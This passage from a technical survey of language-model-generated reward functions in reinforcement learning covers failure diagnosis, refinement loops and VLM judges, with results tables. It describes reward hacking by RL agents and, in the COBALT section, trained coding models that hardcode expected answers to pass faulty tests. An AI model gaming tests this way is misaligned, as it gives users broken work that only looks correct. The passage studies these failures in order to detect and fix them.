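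When the agent has just picked up the key and has about 600 steps left, keeping the door closed is worth about 1.0 at γ = 0.99, four times the 0.25 bonus for opening it. An agent that had learned the way to the goal would still open the door, because it would get 0.25 immediately and about 0.84 from the goal ten steps later, a total of roughly 1.09. An agent that has never reached the goal has not learned to expect the 0.84, so by its current estimates, opening the door reduces its return by about 0.75.

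The best policy under this program may therefore be the right one, even though training pushes the agent away from it. Agents succeeded in 29% of attempts during the 500-episode probe run, so the bonus did not block learning completely. Wang and colleagues also classify this bonus as reward flooding. Unlike the forward-step bonus, it rewards a necessary step, but the fault is that it rewards that step continuously.

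### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

A reward can also work only because it suits the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues describe this risk in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), the source of the practitioner survey that Ma and colleagues cite. A designer who keeps training the same algorithm and adjusting the reward may end up with a reward that works well only in that setup.

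Booth and colleagues used Hungry-Thirsty, a grid task that later appeared in a user study by Muslimani and colleagues, to test whether rewards can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings. Computational experiments confirmed that they can, so the best reward for one setup can be a poor choice for another. Booth and colleagues then observed experienced practitioners designing rewards and found signs of the same overfitting.

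The practitioners also tended to judge each state and action on its own. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over an episode, so rewards that seem sensible for individual steps can together encourage the wrong behaviour. The forward-step bonus has this fault. A step forward is usually better than standing still, and 0.02 is a modest reward for one step, but over 640 steps it totals 12.8.

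Automated search repeats the same trial and error on a larger scale. Eureka may try 400 candidates with one algorithm and one set of training settings, which gives it many chances to find a reward that happens to suit them. Wang and colleagues used only PPO and warn that some of the failures they saw may come from the combination of PPO and the reward. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, ran Eureka's search with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, and its rewards outperformed human-designed ones on 12 tabletop robot tasks. This suggests that the search method works with another algorithm, but it is little evidence of whether a finished reward would, because the search wrote new rewards for the new algorithm.

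### Exploiting the simulator

Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the game Riverraid for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they earned a high reward for doing nothing. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

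Simulator errors can cause problems even when the reward is exactly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this case by analogy with reward hacking. The definition keeps the reward fixed and compares two models of how the environment responds to actions. The models are exploitable if policy π scores higher than π′ under one model and lower under the other. For a robot, one model is the simulator and the other is the physical world.

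The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee safety, although it can for rewards. The paper does give a limited guarantee for short planning horizons, where rewards far in the future count for little. If the simulator is accurate enough, a reversal cannot reduce performance by more than a chosen amount.

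The risk matters in practice for generated rewards because language models usually write them for a simulator. *DrEureka* (2024), a follow-up to Eureka, trained policies in simulation and then ran them on physical robots, including a four-legged one. Its prompt for the reward code includes a safety instruction to discourage fast but violent movements that a simulator permits and a real robot cannot perform safely. According to Lee and colleagues, this kind of prompting makes the rewards less hackable. However, such instructions can only cover hazards that the designer or the language model anticipates, and a bug like the one in Riverraid would be hard to foresee.

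Other exploits do not rely on simulator errors. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a humanoid threw a package to its destination instead of pushing it there, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

### Partial credit for programs

The question of whether to reward partial progress also arises in language-model training. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write programs and revise them over several turns. The reward for each program, chosen by people rather than a language model, was the share of hidden tests it passed. A program that passes 12 of 16 tests earns 0.75 even though it is wrong, so the model can learn from partial progress before it can solve the whole problem.

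After training, Chen and colleagues checked how the models responded to faulty feedback. In problems with several public tests, they swapped the expected answers of two tests so that no correct program could pass. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and could revise its program. GPT-5 then classified the harmful revisions, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on 47 of 50 examples.

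The number of revisions classified as hacking rose from 61 to 196 for one model and from 229 to 855 for the other. Most of the second model's increase came from revisions that wrote expected answers directly into the program, which rose from 73 to 435. That model's success rate on these problems fell from 47.0% on the first attempt to 41.4% after eight revisions.

These results do not show that partial credit was the cause, because Chen and colleagues did not train a comparison model rewarded only for passing every test. The trained models also initially wrote more correct programs, so they may have had more to break. Another plausible cause is that the feedback during ordinary training was reliable, so changing a program to satisfy a failed test was usually rewarded. When Chen and colleagues added examples with faulty tests to the training data and kept the same reward, the second model's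 count fell from 855 to 85.

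## Diagnosing and repairing a failing reward

When an agent walks in circles to collect a forward-step bonus, the designer can ask the language model for a new reward or find the fault and fix it. Wang and colleagues favour fixing it, arguing that generated rewards fail in a few recurring ways and that designing them is therefore a kind of debugging. Their method, diagnostic refinement, raised success rates on two MiniGrid tasks by about 39 and 56 percentage points over the model's first attempt. Their control experiments suggest that much of this gain came from general advice in the prompt, and that the automatic diagnosis can mislead the model.

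### The refinement loop

On MiniGrid tasks, the method works as follows:

1. The language model writes a reward program, and the sandbox checks that it runs.
2. A new agent trains on it for a 500-episode probe run.
3. A script measures the agent's success rate and its mean reward per episode, including bonuses. If success is at least 95%, skip to step 6.
4. Otherwise, the script compares the two numbers with fixed rules and adds any warnings to the next prompt.
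5. The model revises the program. Return to step 2, unless this was the third revision.
6. A new agent trains on the latest program for 3,000 episodes.

There are three warnings:

| Warning | Mean reward | Success rate | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% | None |
| Shaping too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 10% | None |
| Learning plateau | Any | Between 10% and 70% | More than 1,000 probe episodes, with success rising by less than 5 points |

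The plateau warning can never appear after a 500-episode probe, so only the other two rules were active in the main experiments.

The refinement prompt also contains the current code, the two measurements and a fixed list of common mistakes, which is included whether or not a rule has fired. The mistakes include rewarding every step, confusing action numbers with directions, and using a bonus of 0.1, which may be too small. The list also includes a recommendation to track the agent's position.

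### Reading a probe log

The table applies the rules to four invented probe runs on DoorKey-8×8. The rewards in runs B, C and D are meant to give one-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door.

| Run | Mean reward | Success | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.90 | 5% | Reward hacking | The agent circles to collect a forward-step bonus |
| B | 0.02 | 2% | Shaping too weak | The code looks for event text that the simulator never produces |
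| C | 0.56 | 12% | Reward hacking | The agent nearly always opens the door and has begun to reach the goal |
| D | 0.30 | 15% | None | The agent often picks up the key but rarely opens the door |

Only the warning for run A is correct. In run B, larger bonuses would not help, because the agent would never receive them. In run C, the agent picks up the key in 95% of episodes and opens the door in 90%, which gives it an average of 0.46. Its first successes add about 0.10, so the total passes 0.5 even though the agent is making real progress.

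The first prompt's recommended one-time bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 make cases like run C likely. Two bonuses of 0.3 exceed the cut-off, so in a task with several subgoals, the agent can trigger the warning just by learning the early ones.

A designer can calculate a better cut-off from the reward. In run C, the one-time bonuses add up to 0.5. While success is below 20%, the goal reward can add at most 0.2 to the average, so a mean above 0.7 could only come from repeated bonuses. A cut-off of 0.7 flags run A but not run C. Recording each bonus separately, as Eureka does, would also reveal the problem in run B.

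### A published repair

Wang and colleagues publish the history of one DoorKey-8×8 run, which began with the program that rewarded the agent for holding the key:

| Program | Probe success | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29% | One-time bonuses, plus 0.01 per step for holding the key |
| First revision | 67% | No per-step bonus, but a bonus for reaching a new furthest x-coordinate |
| Second revision | 78% | A larger door bonus and a penalty for standing still |
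| Third revision | No probe run | 99% success after full training |

None of these probe results could have triggered a warning, because success was always above 20% and the probes were too short for the plateau rule. The model still removed the per-step bonus, probably because the fixed list includes advice against such bonuses.

The final program changes the first program's reward in only three ways. It removes the key-holding bonus, raises the door bonus from 0.25 to 0.3, and replaces the penalty late in the episode with a deduction of 0.05 per step once the agent has stayed on one square for more than 60 steps. It also records how far the agent has travelled on each side of the door but gives no reward for it.

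### Results across tasks

The table shows average success rates over 10 seeds in the main experiment. The first nine tasks are from MiniGrid and the last two involve simulated robot arms.

| Task | No shaping | First generated reward | Refined reward | Human-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
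| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

Refinement helped most on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the first reward worked in some runs and failed in others. Both improvements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Results on KeyCorridor were still unreliable, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points between seeds.

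On LavaGap and FourRooms, the first reward made the agent perform worse, and refinement undid only part of the harm. A designer who compared the refined reward only with the first one would see an improvement on both tasks but miss that the agent would have done better without either reward.

Refinement did not help on the three hardest MiniGrid tasks. Every method stayed below 1% success on two of them: BlockedUnlockPickup, where the agent must move a ball out of the way before it can use the key and door, and MultiRoom-N6, where it must cross six rooms. If no probe run succeeds, the success rate cannot show whether a revision has helped.

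The table's comparison of the first and refined rewards also mixes the effect of correcting a reward with the effect of giving the model better instructions. The first rewards came from the basic prompt, which lacks some of the advice the model received during refinement.

### Removing the diagnosis

Wang and colleagues tested the feedback by removing parts of it. In one condition, they kept the measurements and the fixed list of mistakes but removed the live warnings. In another, they also removed the list, so the model was given only its two scores and told that the results were suboptimal.

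| Feedback to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, list and warnings | 97.6% ± 3.0 | 86.7% ± 28.5 |
| Scores and list | 87.6% ± 30.6 | 70.7% ± 42.9 |
| Scores only | 68.6% ± 38.9 | 11.5% ± 10.1 |

The model needed more than scores to improve its first reward. When it revised the reward using scores alone, success on KeyCorridor fell from 31.2% to about the level without shaping, and success on UnlockPickup fell from 15.8% to 6.8%. Revising a reward without guidance may therefore be worse than keeping the original.

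The fixed list accounts for most of the difference on KeyCorridor. Adding it to the scores raised success by 59 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 32 to 84. On DoorKey-8×8 it added 19 points, but the interval includes zero.

The live warnings added another 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, but both intervals include zero. Nearly all of the DoorKey difference comes from one seed, on which the agent reached 1% success without the warnings and 100% with them. Over the other nine seeds, the averages are 97.2% and 97.3%. The warnings may have caused the improvement on that one seed, or the model may have written a better program by chance.

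A likely reason for the list's success is that it covers faults the rules cannot detect. Wang and colleagues classified failed programs by hand and found that misunderstandings of the interface were the most common fault in MiniGrid. If a program misreads an action number, the mean reward and success rate don't identify the error, but the list includes it.

The same audit suggests that a language model could make the diagnosis. When a model labelled the programs, its label matched the researchers' in 32 of the 34 cases it classified as reward flooding or an interface error. Its accuracy across all categories was lower, at 71.4%. The researchers supplied the reference labels themselves, so the audit does not show whether independent reviewers would assign the same ones.

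### Starting with a better prompt

If most of the improvement comes from the advice, the designer can include it from the start. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the complete interface description in every prompt. Within each run, the first and refined rewards shared the same starting program, instructions and training seed. The table shows average success over 10 runs.

| Model | Task | First reward | Refined reward | Difference in points (95% interval) |
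|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

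None of the six differences is significant after correction for multiple tests. Haiku's large gain on KeyCorridor in the main experiment did not reappear. Its refined rewards did slightly worse than its first ones and about 40 points worse than the refined rewards in the main experiment.

The result for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor is more encouraging than its corrected p-value of 0.75 suggests. Refinement raised success in four of the ten runs, from an average of about 60% to nearly 100%, and left it unchanged in the other six, where it was already at least 99%.

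Even a perfect repair in those four runs could not have reached statistical significance. The signs of the four non-zero differences can be arranged in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and two of these are as extreme as the observed result, so p = 2/16 = 0.125. The correction for the table's six comparisons multiplies this by six. Testing whether refinement repairs a strong model's failures would require many more runs in which its first reward fails.

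Most of the revisions in this experiment may have been unnecessary. Haiku and DeepSeek each produced 80 accepted programs in 20 runs, the maximum of four per run, so no run seems to have stopped early. Yet DeepSeek's first programs for DoorKey-8×8 led to 99.5% success after full training. Each probe trains a new agent for only 500 episodes, which can be too few to reach the 95% threshold even with a good reward.

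### False alarms on KeyCorridor

Wang and colleagues also removed one rule at a time and repeated the experiment with three seeds:

| Rules in use | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 93% | 71% |
| No hacking rule | 95% | 100% |
| No weak-shaping rule | 64% | 100% |
| No plateau rule | 97% | 18% |

They conclude that the hacking rule raises false alarms on KeyCorridor and causes the model to damage working rewards. Run C in the invented log shows how this could happen. KeyCorridor has three subgoals, so an agent that has learned the first two can earn more than 0.5 even though it does not yet complete the task often.

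In the last row, removing the plateau rule lowered success on KeyCorridor by 53 points, even though the rule cannot fire in a 500-episode probe and removing it should have no effect. Chance differences between programs and training runs can therefore change success by more than the 29 points gained by removing the hacking rule, so that gain may also be due to chance.

Another experiment suggests that false alarms from the hacking rule were not the main problem on KeyCorridor. If they were, raising the rule's cut-off should have helped, but with up to five seeds per setting, success fell from 74.0% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 53.2% at 0.5 and 48.2% at 1.0. On DoorKey-8×8, success rose from 80.0% to 94.2% and 98.6% at the same cut-offs. False alarms are plausible on KeyCorridor, but these experiments are too small to show how much harm they do.

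### False alarms without a success signal

The hacking rule always raises false alarms on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two simulated robots that run and hop. These tasks have dense rewards and no definition of success, so the measured success rate is always zero. With a mean reward per episode of around 2,000, the rule fired in every round, and the model responded by removing useful terms from the reward.

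Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with a comparison of the average return in the two halves of the probe run. If the return falls by more than 10%, the prompt includes a warning that it is declining. If it changes by less than 5%, the warning is that it has stagnated. The new prompt omits the success rate and suggests bonuses for speed and stability, each worth less than 10% of a typical episode's return.

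| Average return | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1,864 ± 749 | 453 ± 104 |
| First generated reward | 2,190 ± 405 | 485 ± 101 |
| Refined with the hacking rule | 2,040 ± 685 | 525 ± 161 |
| Refined with return trends | 2,215 ± 485 | 472 ± 112 |

The change stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve either robot's performance. On Hopper, the faulty version had the higher average, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The harm from the false alarms is clearer in the generated code, from which the model removed useful terms, than in the final returns. In the earlier comparison of training budgets, Hopper benefited more from longer training than from a new reward.

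Before using a rule, designers can check it for this kind of error by applying it to the training log of an agent that already performs well, such as one trained on a human-designed reward. If the rule flags reward hacking in that log, the rule is at fault.

### How models respond to a wrong diagnosis

A false alarm does harm only if the language model acts on it. Research on repairing ordinary programs gives mixed evidence. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave language models a faulty program with a correct human diagnosis, a confident diagnosis of the wrong location, or no diagnosis. Models did better with the correct diagnosis than with none. The wrong diagnosis caused the steepest fall in the share of tests passed, and open-source models did worse with it than with no diagnosis.

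*When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) tested older models such as GPT-4o and found them generally robust to incorrect feedback. Correct feedback improved programs more often, but many also improved after incorrect feedback. These results may differ from those of the 2026 experiment because the wrong diagnoses in that experiment were deliberately specific and confident.

The hacking warning is worded with the same confidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the label "REWARD HACKING DETECTED" makes the model more likely to overcorrect, and they suggest testing softer or more specific wording. For run C, the prompt could report how often the agent earned each bonus and reached the goal, without naming a fault. It would then include evidence that the first two bonuses were working.

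### Returning to an earlier reward

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad revision. Suppose three successive programs have probe success rates of 30%, 65% and 20%. Diagnostic refinement revises the third program instead of returning to the second, then trains on the result without probing it first.

MLREF, a module-based method from Liu and colleagues, restores its previous modules after a failed round. Before each revision, the language model compares the latest modules and training results with the best ones so far. The prompt forbids it from proposing code during this analysis, which keeps the diagnosis separate from the repair.

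Liu and colleagues found that Eureka's and RF-Agent's scores swung sharply between rounds on two robot-hand tasks, while MLREF's were steadier. On one, a two-handed catching task, Eureka scored well in the first round and then declined steeply. The comparison with RF-Agent is biased toward MLREF. Each point on MLREF's curve is the best of up to nine rewards from three separate searches, which hides many of the failures, whereas each point on RF-Agent's curve is a single new reward.

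A simpler safeguard for diagnostic refinement would be to save every program with its probe score and train on the best one. Testing the third revision as well would take another 500 episodes, raising the total by about 11%, from 4,500 to 5,000.

### Rewards that suit one stage of training

A low probe score can also mean that the agent is not yet ready for the reward. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards at several points in training by copying the partly trained agent, training each copy briefly on a different reward and measuring its task performance. The copies at each point started with the same skills, so differences in luck earlier in training could not affect the comparison.

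On Franka Cabinet, where a robot arm opens a cabinet, early comparisons of rewards were unstable or favoured a dense reward that helped the agent get started. Later comparisons consistently favoured a reward closer to the task itself. RHyVE keeps the current reward when the rankings are unstable or the margins are small.

Wu and colleagues then tested switching from the dense reward to the task-like one during training. Over eight seeds, agents trained on the task-like reward from the start reached an average peak success of 21.5% and ended at 2.2%. With a short warm-up on the dense reward, the figures were 38.9% and 16.3%. Doubling the warm-up reduced them to 23.3% and 8.9%. The best schedule varied between sets of generated rewards, and results differed greatly between seeds, so the experiment does not support a standard warm-up length.

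A designer can switch rewards instead of rewriting one. If a reward fails with an untrained agent, a short test with a partly trained agent can show whether the code is faulty or the reward is only useful later in training.

### When to repair a reward

The best-supported step is to improve the first prompt. A designer should document every field and action in it and list the common mistakes before requesting any revisions. With a strong model, the first reward may then need no repair, and a longer probe is a better way to check this than an automatic rewrite.

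If the reward still fails, the designer should look at the individual bonuses and a few recorded episodes before giving the model a diagnosis. Numerical rules can help the designer choose which runs to inspect, but their cut-offs have to fit the reward's bonuses. Rules based on success should be turned off when the task has no success signal. The designer should also train an agent without the shaping reward alongside the shaped ones, because on tasks like LavaGap the best repair may be to remove that reward.

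Repair is most promising when the agent completes some subgoals and then gets stuck, because the fault is easier to locate. If every revision leaves success near zero, as on BlockedUnlockPickup, simplifying the task or changing how the agent explores will probably help more than rewriting the reward again.

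## Judging behaviour when the success measure is missing or incomplete

A designer who repairs a reward needs a way to tell whether the agent has improved. On DoorKey the success rate is enough, because the designer only wants the agent to reach the goal. On other tasks the score omits part of the instruction, as when a benchmark counts a thrown package as a delivery. Some tasks have no score, because nobody has a formula for qualities like good sportsmanship in a car race. In both cases, researchers have people or VLMs judge recordings of the trained agent. A judge can catch faults that a score doesn't measure, but its verdict is another proxy for the task objective and can be wrong.

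### The Reward Design Agent

Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent (RDA) for tasks whose success test is incomplete. They define a good reward as one whose trained policy matches a written instruction. The search resembles Eureka's, except that GPT-5 also reviews what the agent did:

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into about five to ten subtasks.
2. It writes several reward programs, each a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks plus a large one-time reward for success.
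3. An agent trains on each program. Training can continue from the best policy of the previous round.
4. GPT-5 reviews three recorded episodes per policy. It receives images, the reward code and the value of each reward component over time. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score.
5. The program keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average subtask score.
6. GPT-5 can reword one subtask, and it then revises the reward code to fix the faults it described.

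The search runs for five rounds. The environment code in the prompts includes the benchmark's success condition, so RDA supplements a success test rather than replacing it.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, which they reran with GPT-5 and the same instructions and number of candidates as for RDA. They also trained some agents on the benchmarks' human-designed dense rewards and others on the success test alone. They used 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench: pushing an object, delivering a package, going through a door and shooting a basketball. Each task had three seeds.

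Lee and colleagues used the benchmark's success rate and an alignment rate based on ratings by GPT-4.1. The model rated five videos of each policy, four times per video, on how well the behaviour followed the instruction, using a scale from 1 to 5. They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
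|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka with GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-designed dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success test only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the dense rewards on HumanoidBench, but its per-task results average to the lower figures in the table.

The visual review made little difference on the tabletop tasks. RDA's small lead in success comes from one task, plugging in a charger, where its policies succeeded 67% of the time and those trained with the other rewards never did. On the other 11 tasks, Eureka's average success was higher than RDA's, at 0.95 against 0.92. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka's policies succeeded somewhat more often but followed the instructions less closely.

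### Repairing the package reward

In the package task, the humanoid has to walk behind a box, place both hands on it and push it to a destination. The success test checks only whether the box is within 10 cm of the destination. The agent reached a 100% success rate within the first two rounds of the RDA search, but its alignment was only 0.30 because it moved the box by leaning on it with its torso. A search guided only by success would have had nothing left to improve. RDA kept revising the reward and raised alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

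Lee and colleagues publish one round of this process in detail. One subtask was to place both hands firmly on the rear face of the box. In the recorded episode, the humanoid crouched and leaned on the box, and its hand-contact reward was only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40, out of a possible 1. GPT-5 gave the subtask a score of 0.5 and concluded that the rewards for moving the box outweighed the one for hand contact. It reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms, then changed the reward code. In simplified form, the new code is:

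```python
hand_contact = (left + right) / 2
both_hands = min(left, right)

box_forward = box_forward_raw * both_hands
progress = progress_raw * both_hands
```

Suppose the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the hand-contact term still gives half its full reward. The minimum is 0.1, so moving the box forward now earns only a tenth of what it did before. An agent that pushes with its torso and keeps its hands away from the box earns almost nothing for moving it.

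The new code has its own weakness. Despite their names, `left` and `right` measure how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face. A hand can score well without touching the box, and two hands placed firmly on it 40 cm apart each score only about 0.36. Later reviews might reveal the odd posture this encourages, but the success test would not.

### How much the visual review contributes

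To find out which parts of RDA matter, Lee and colleagues added them to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results over the charger and package tasks.

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also continues from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also reviews recorded episodes | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also uses subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Nearly all of the improvement in alignment came from the visual review. Judging by the paper's per-task results, the subtasks added almost nothing to success, although Lee and colleagues credit them with the final rise. The full system's results are 0.67 on the charger task and 1.00 on the package task, which average to 0.84.

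RDA still needs many training runs. With one candidate per round instead of eight, alignment on the two tasks fell from 0.84 to 0.46 and success from 1.00 to 0.20. A full search takes 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one.

### A perfect rating for a failed task

On the basketball task, RDA's policies never succeeded but received an alignment rating of 1.00 from GPT-4.1, while Eureka's policies succeeded 33% of the time and received 0.50. The rating should be stricter than the success test, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to give the top mark only to videos in which the agent achieves every goal.

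The rating is more likely to be at fault than the success test. Lee and colleagues report that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the agent from learning to throw it into the basket. Without the basketball result, RDA's lead over Eureka in average alignment on the humanoid tasks falls from 0.23 to 0.14 (0.60 versus 0.46).

The charger task has a milder version of the same problem, with an alignment of 1.00 and a success rate of 0.67. The plug has to be within 5 mm of its target position, a margin that may be too small to see in a video. A VLM can recognise that a robot is pushing with its torso, but the simulator is much better at measuring a final position.

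RDA's average subtask score can also favour an agent that doesn't finish. Suppose a task has seven subtasks. A policy that does the first six perfectly and fails the last scores 6/7, or 0.86. A policy that completes the task but gets half credit for four subtasks scores 5/7, or 0.71. If the success test is reliable for what it measures, a designer could avoid this by choosing the best-aligned policy among those that pass it.

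### Racing without a task score

Finishing position is an incomplete measure of good racing because an agent can gain places by ramming other cars or cutting corners. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* presents a system that searches for rewards without a task score in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. Its only task description is one sentence about winning races, obeying the usual rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship. The benchmark is GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward that experts refined by hand.

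The search has four rounds, each with these steps:

1. A language model writes ten reward programs from a documented list of the game's variables.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the VLM's choices in earlier rounds, as measured by the trajectory alignment coefficient.
3. An agent trains on each of the five for a fifth of the length of a full training run.
4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of agents, ten pairs in all.
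5. A Bradley–Terry model turns the ten choices into a ranking.
6. A person watches the top-ranked agent and writes comments, which go into the next prompt along with the agent's reward code and training data.

The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 earlier choices to be reliable and had only 30 even in the last round.

Recordings of the races last 10 to 30 minutes, too long for the VLM to process at once. The program therefore uses only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, so an agent that misbehaves only late in the race would go unnoticed. GPT-4.1 receives matching 15-second clips of the two agents from this segment, together with the game's own data for each frame, and describes how their behaviour differs. The researchers found that showing the two clips together was important for getting useful descriptions. A language model then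 reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent, with no option to declare a tie.

The language model interpreted "sportsmanship" fairly consistently. All 200 reward programs from the main experiment discouraged collisions and leaving the track, and 59% rewarded clean overtaking.

### Results against GT Sophy

The researchers ran the whole search ten times and trained agents fully on each final reward. In the test, each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The researchers counted an agent as finishing last if it spent too long in contact with other cars or off the track. They set the limits for these times at the highest values among five GT Sophy agents, which favours GT Sophy.

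| Version | Searches whose agent stayed within the limits | Searches whose agent beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with a person's comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

This test is stronger evidence than RDA's alignment rating because it uses measurements that the search did not use. It is only a partial measure of sportsmanship, though, because it doesn't account for who caused a collision.

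The person's comments made the clearest difference. Ten searches produced an agent that stayed within the limits when a person wrote the comments, but only three did when a language model wrote them, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003 by Fisher's exact test). The difference between three wins over GT Sophy and one could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.58). One of the researchers wrote all the human comments, so the results may be worse for someone who knows less about racing or reinforcement learning.

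The researchers also ran one search each for racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible, which nobody had trained in the game before. People who watched the agents judged that both had learned the intended behaviour, but the researchers had no score or earlier agent to compare them with, so they could not say how close to optimal the agents were.

### Comments instead of scores

Written comments can also guide a search without a VLM. In Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues show the user the learning curve and a video of the trained agent, but not the code. The user describes what is wrong in plain language, GPT-4 rewrites the reward, and a new agent trains on it.

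Comments are especially useful when the original instruction is ambiguous. Xie and colleagues asked for a reward that would make the Ant robot lie down. The first agent lay the wrong way up, which the instruction had not ruled out. After a comment about which way the torso should face, the next agent lay down correctly. A success test written in advance could not have settled the correct orientation, because the user hadn't yet thought about it.

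Xie and colleagues also used comments to revise six reward programs for a cube-stacking task. The language model had written three of them with an example from another task and three without one. Two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% for the programs written with an example, but helped the others less. A comment can point out a fault in the behaviour, but the language model still has to write a reward that an agent can learn from. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for ordinary users.

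Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's numerical feedback with written comments on a humanoid learning to run. They then showed 20 people, in random order, a video of this agent and a video of one trained on Eureka's best reward for speed. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, although it ran slightly slower, and Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. So the task score, which measured only speed, left out something that people cared about. But the study compared only two policies, so it doesn't show how reliably comments produce a better gait.

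### Measures written by a language model

Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt has a language model write the task score. Given a text description of the robot and the objective, such as making Ant run forward as fast as possible, the model proposes a measure of good performance. It then writes one function to calculate the measure from recorded data and another to rank the candidate rewards. LEARN-Opt repeats this process three times to create three "analysers". In every round, each analyser votes for the reward it ranks highest, and LEARN-Opt selects the reward with the most votes.

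These measures are easy to apply, and anyone can read their code. But they can be wrong in the same way as a generated reward, because both depend on the language model's interpretation of the same description.

Cardenoso and Caarls checked the votes against measures that people had defined. They took 150 sets of recorded results from three tasks and counted how often the two methods chose the same candidate. Agreement improved as they increased the number of analysers from one to three, but adding more helped little. Agreement fell when each analyser used more than one measure.

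They also ran the search with the human-defined measures instead of the generated ones. The table shows performance with new training seeds, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. They ran ten searches for each version.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Generated measures, average search | Human-defined measures, average search | Generated measures, best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 7.01 | 8.07 |
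| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 4.53 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Cartpole, angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 6.88 | 3.40 |

Human-defined measures clearly improved the average search result on Ant and the quadcopter, made little difference on the humanoid and cabinet tasks, and worsened the average on Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart).

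Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that LEARN-Opt matches or exceeds Eureka without predefined measures, but they base this mainly on the best of ten searches, which they identified using the human-defined measures. A user without such measures would need another way to choose among the ten results. The average search did worse than the default reward on all five tasks.

### Checking the judges

These studies differ in how they tested their judges:

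| Method | Judge used in the search | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| RDA | GPT-5 | None reported, for GPT-5's scores or GPT-4.1's final ratings |
| Gran Turismo system | GPT-4.1 | Ten people labelled pairs of agents |
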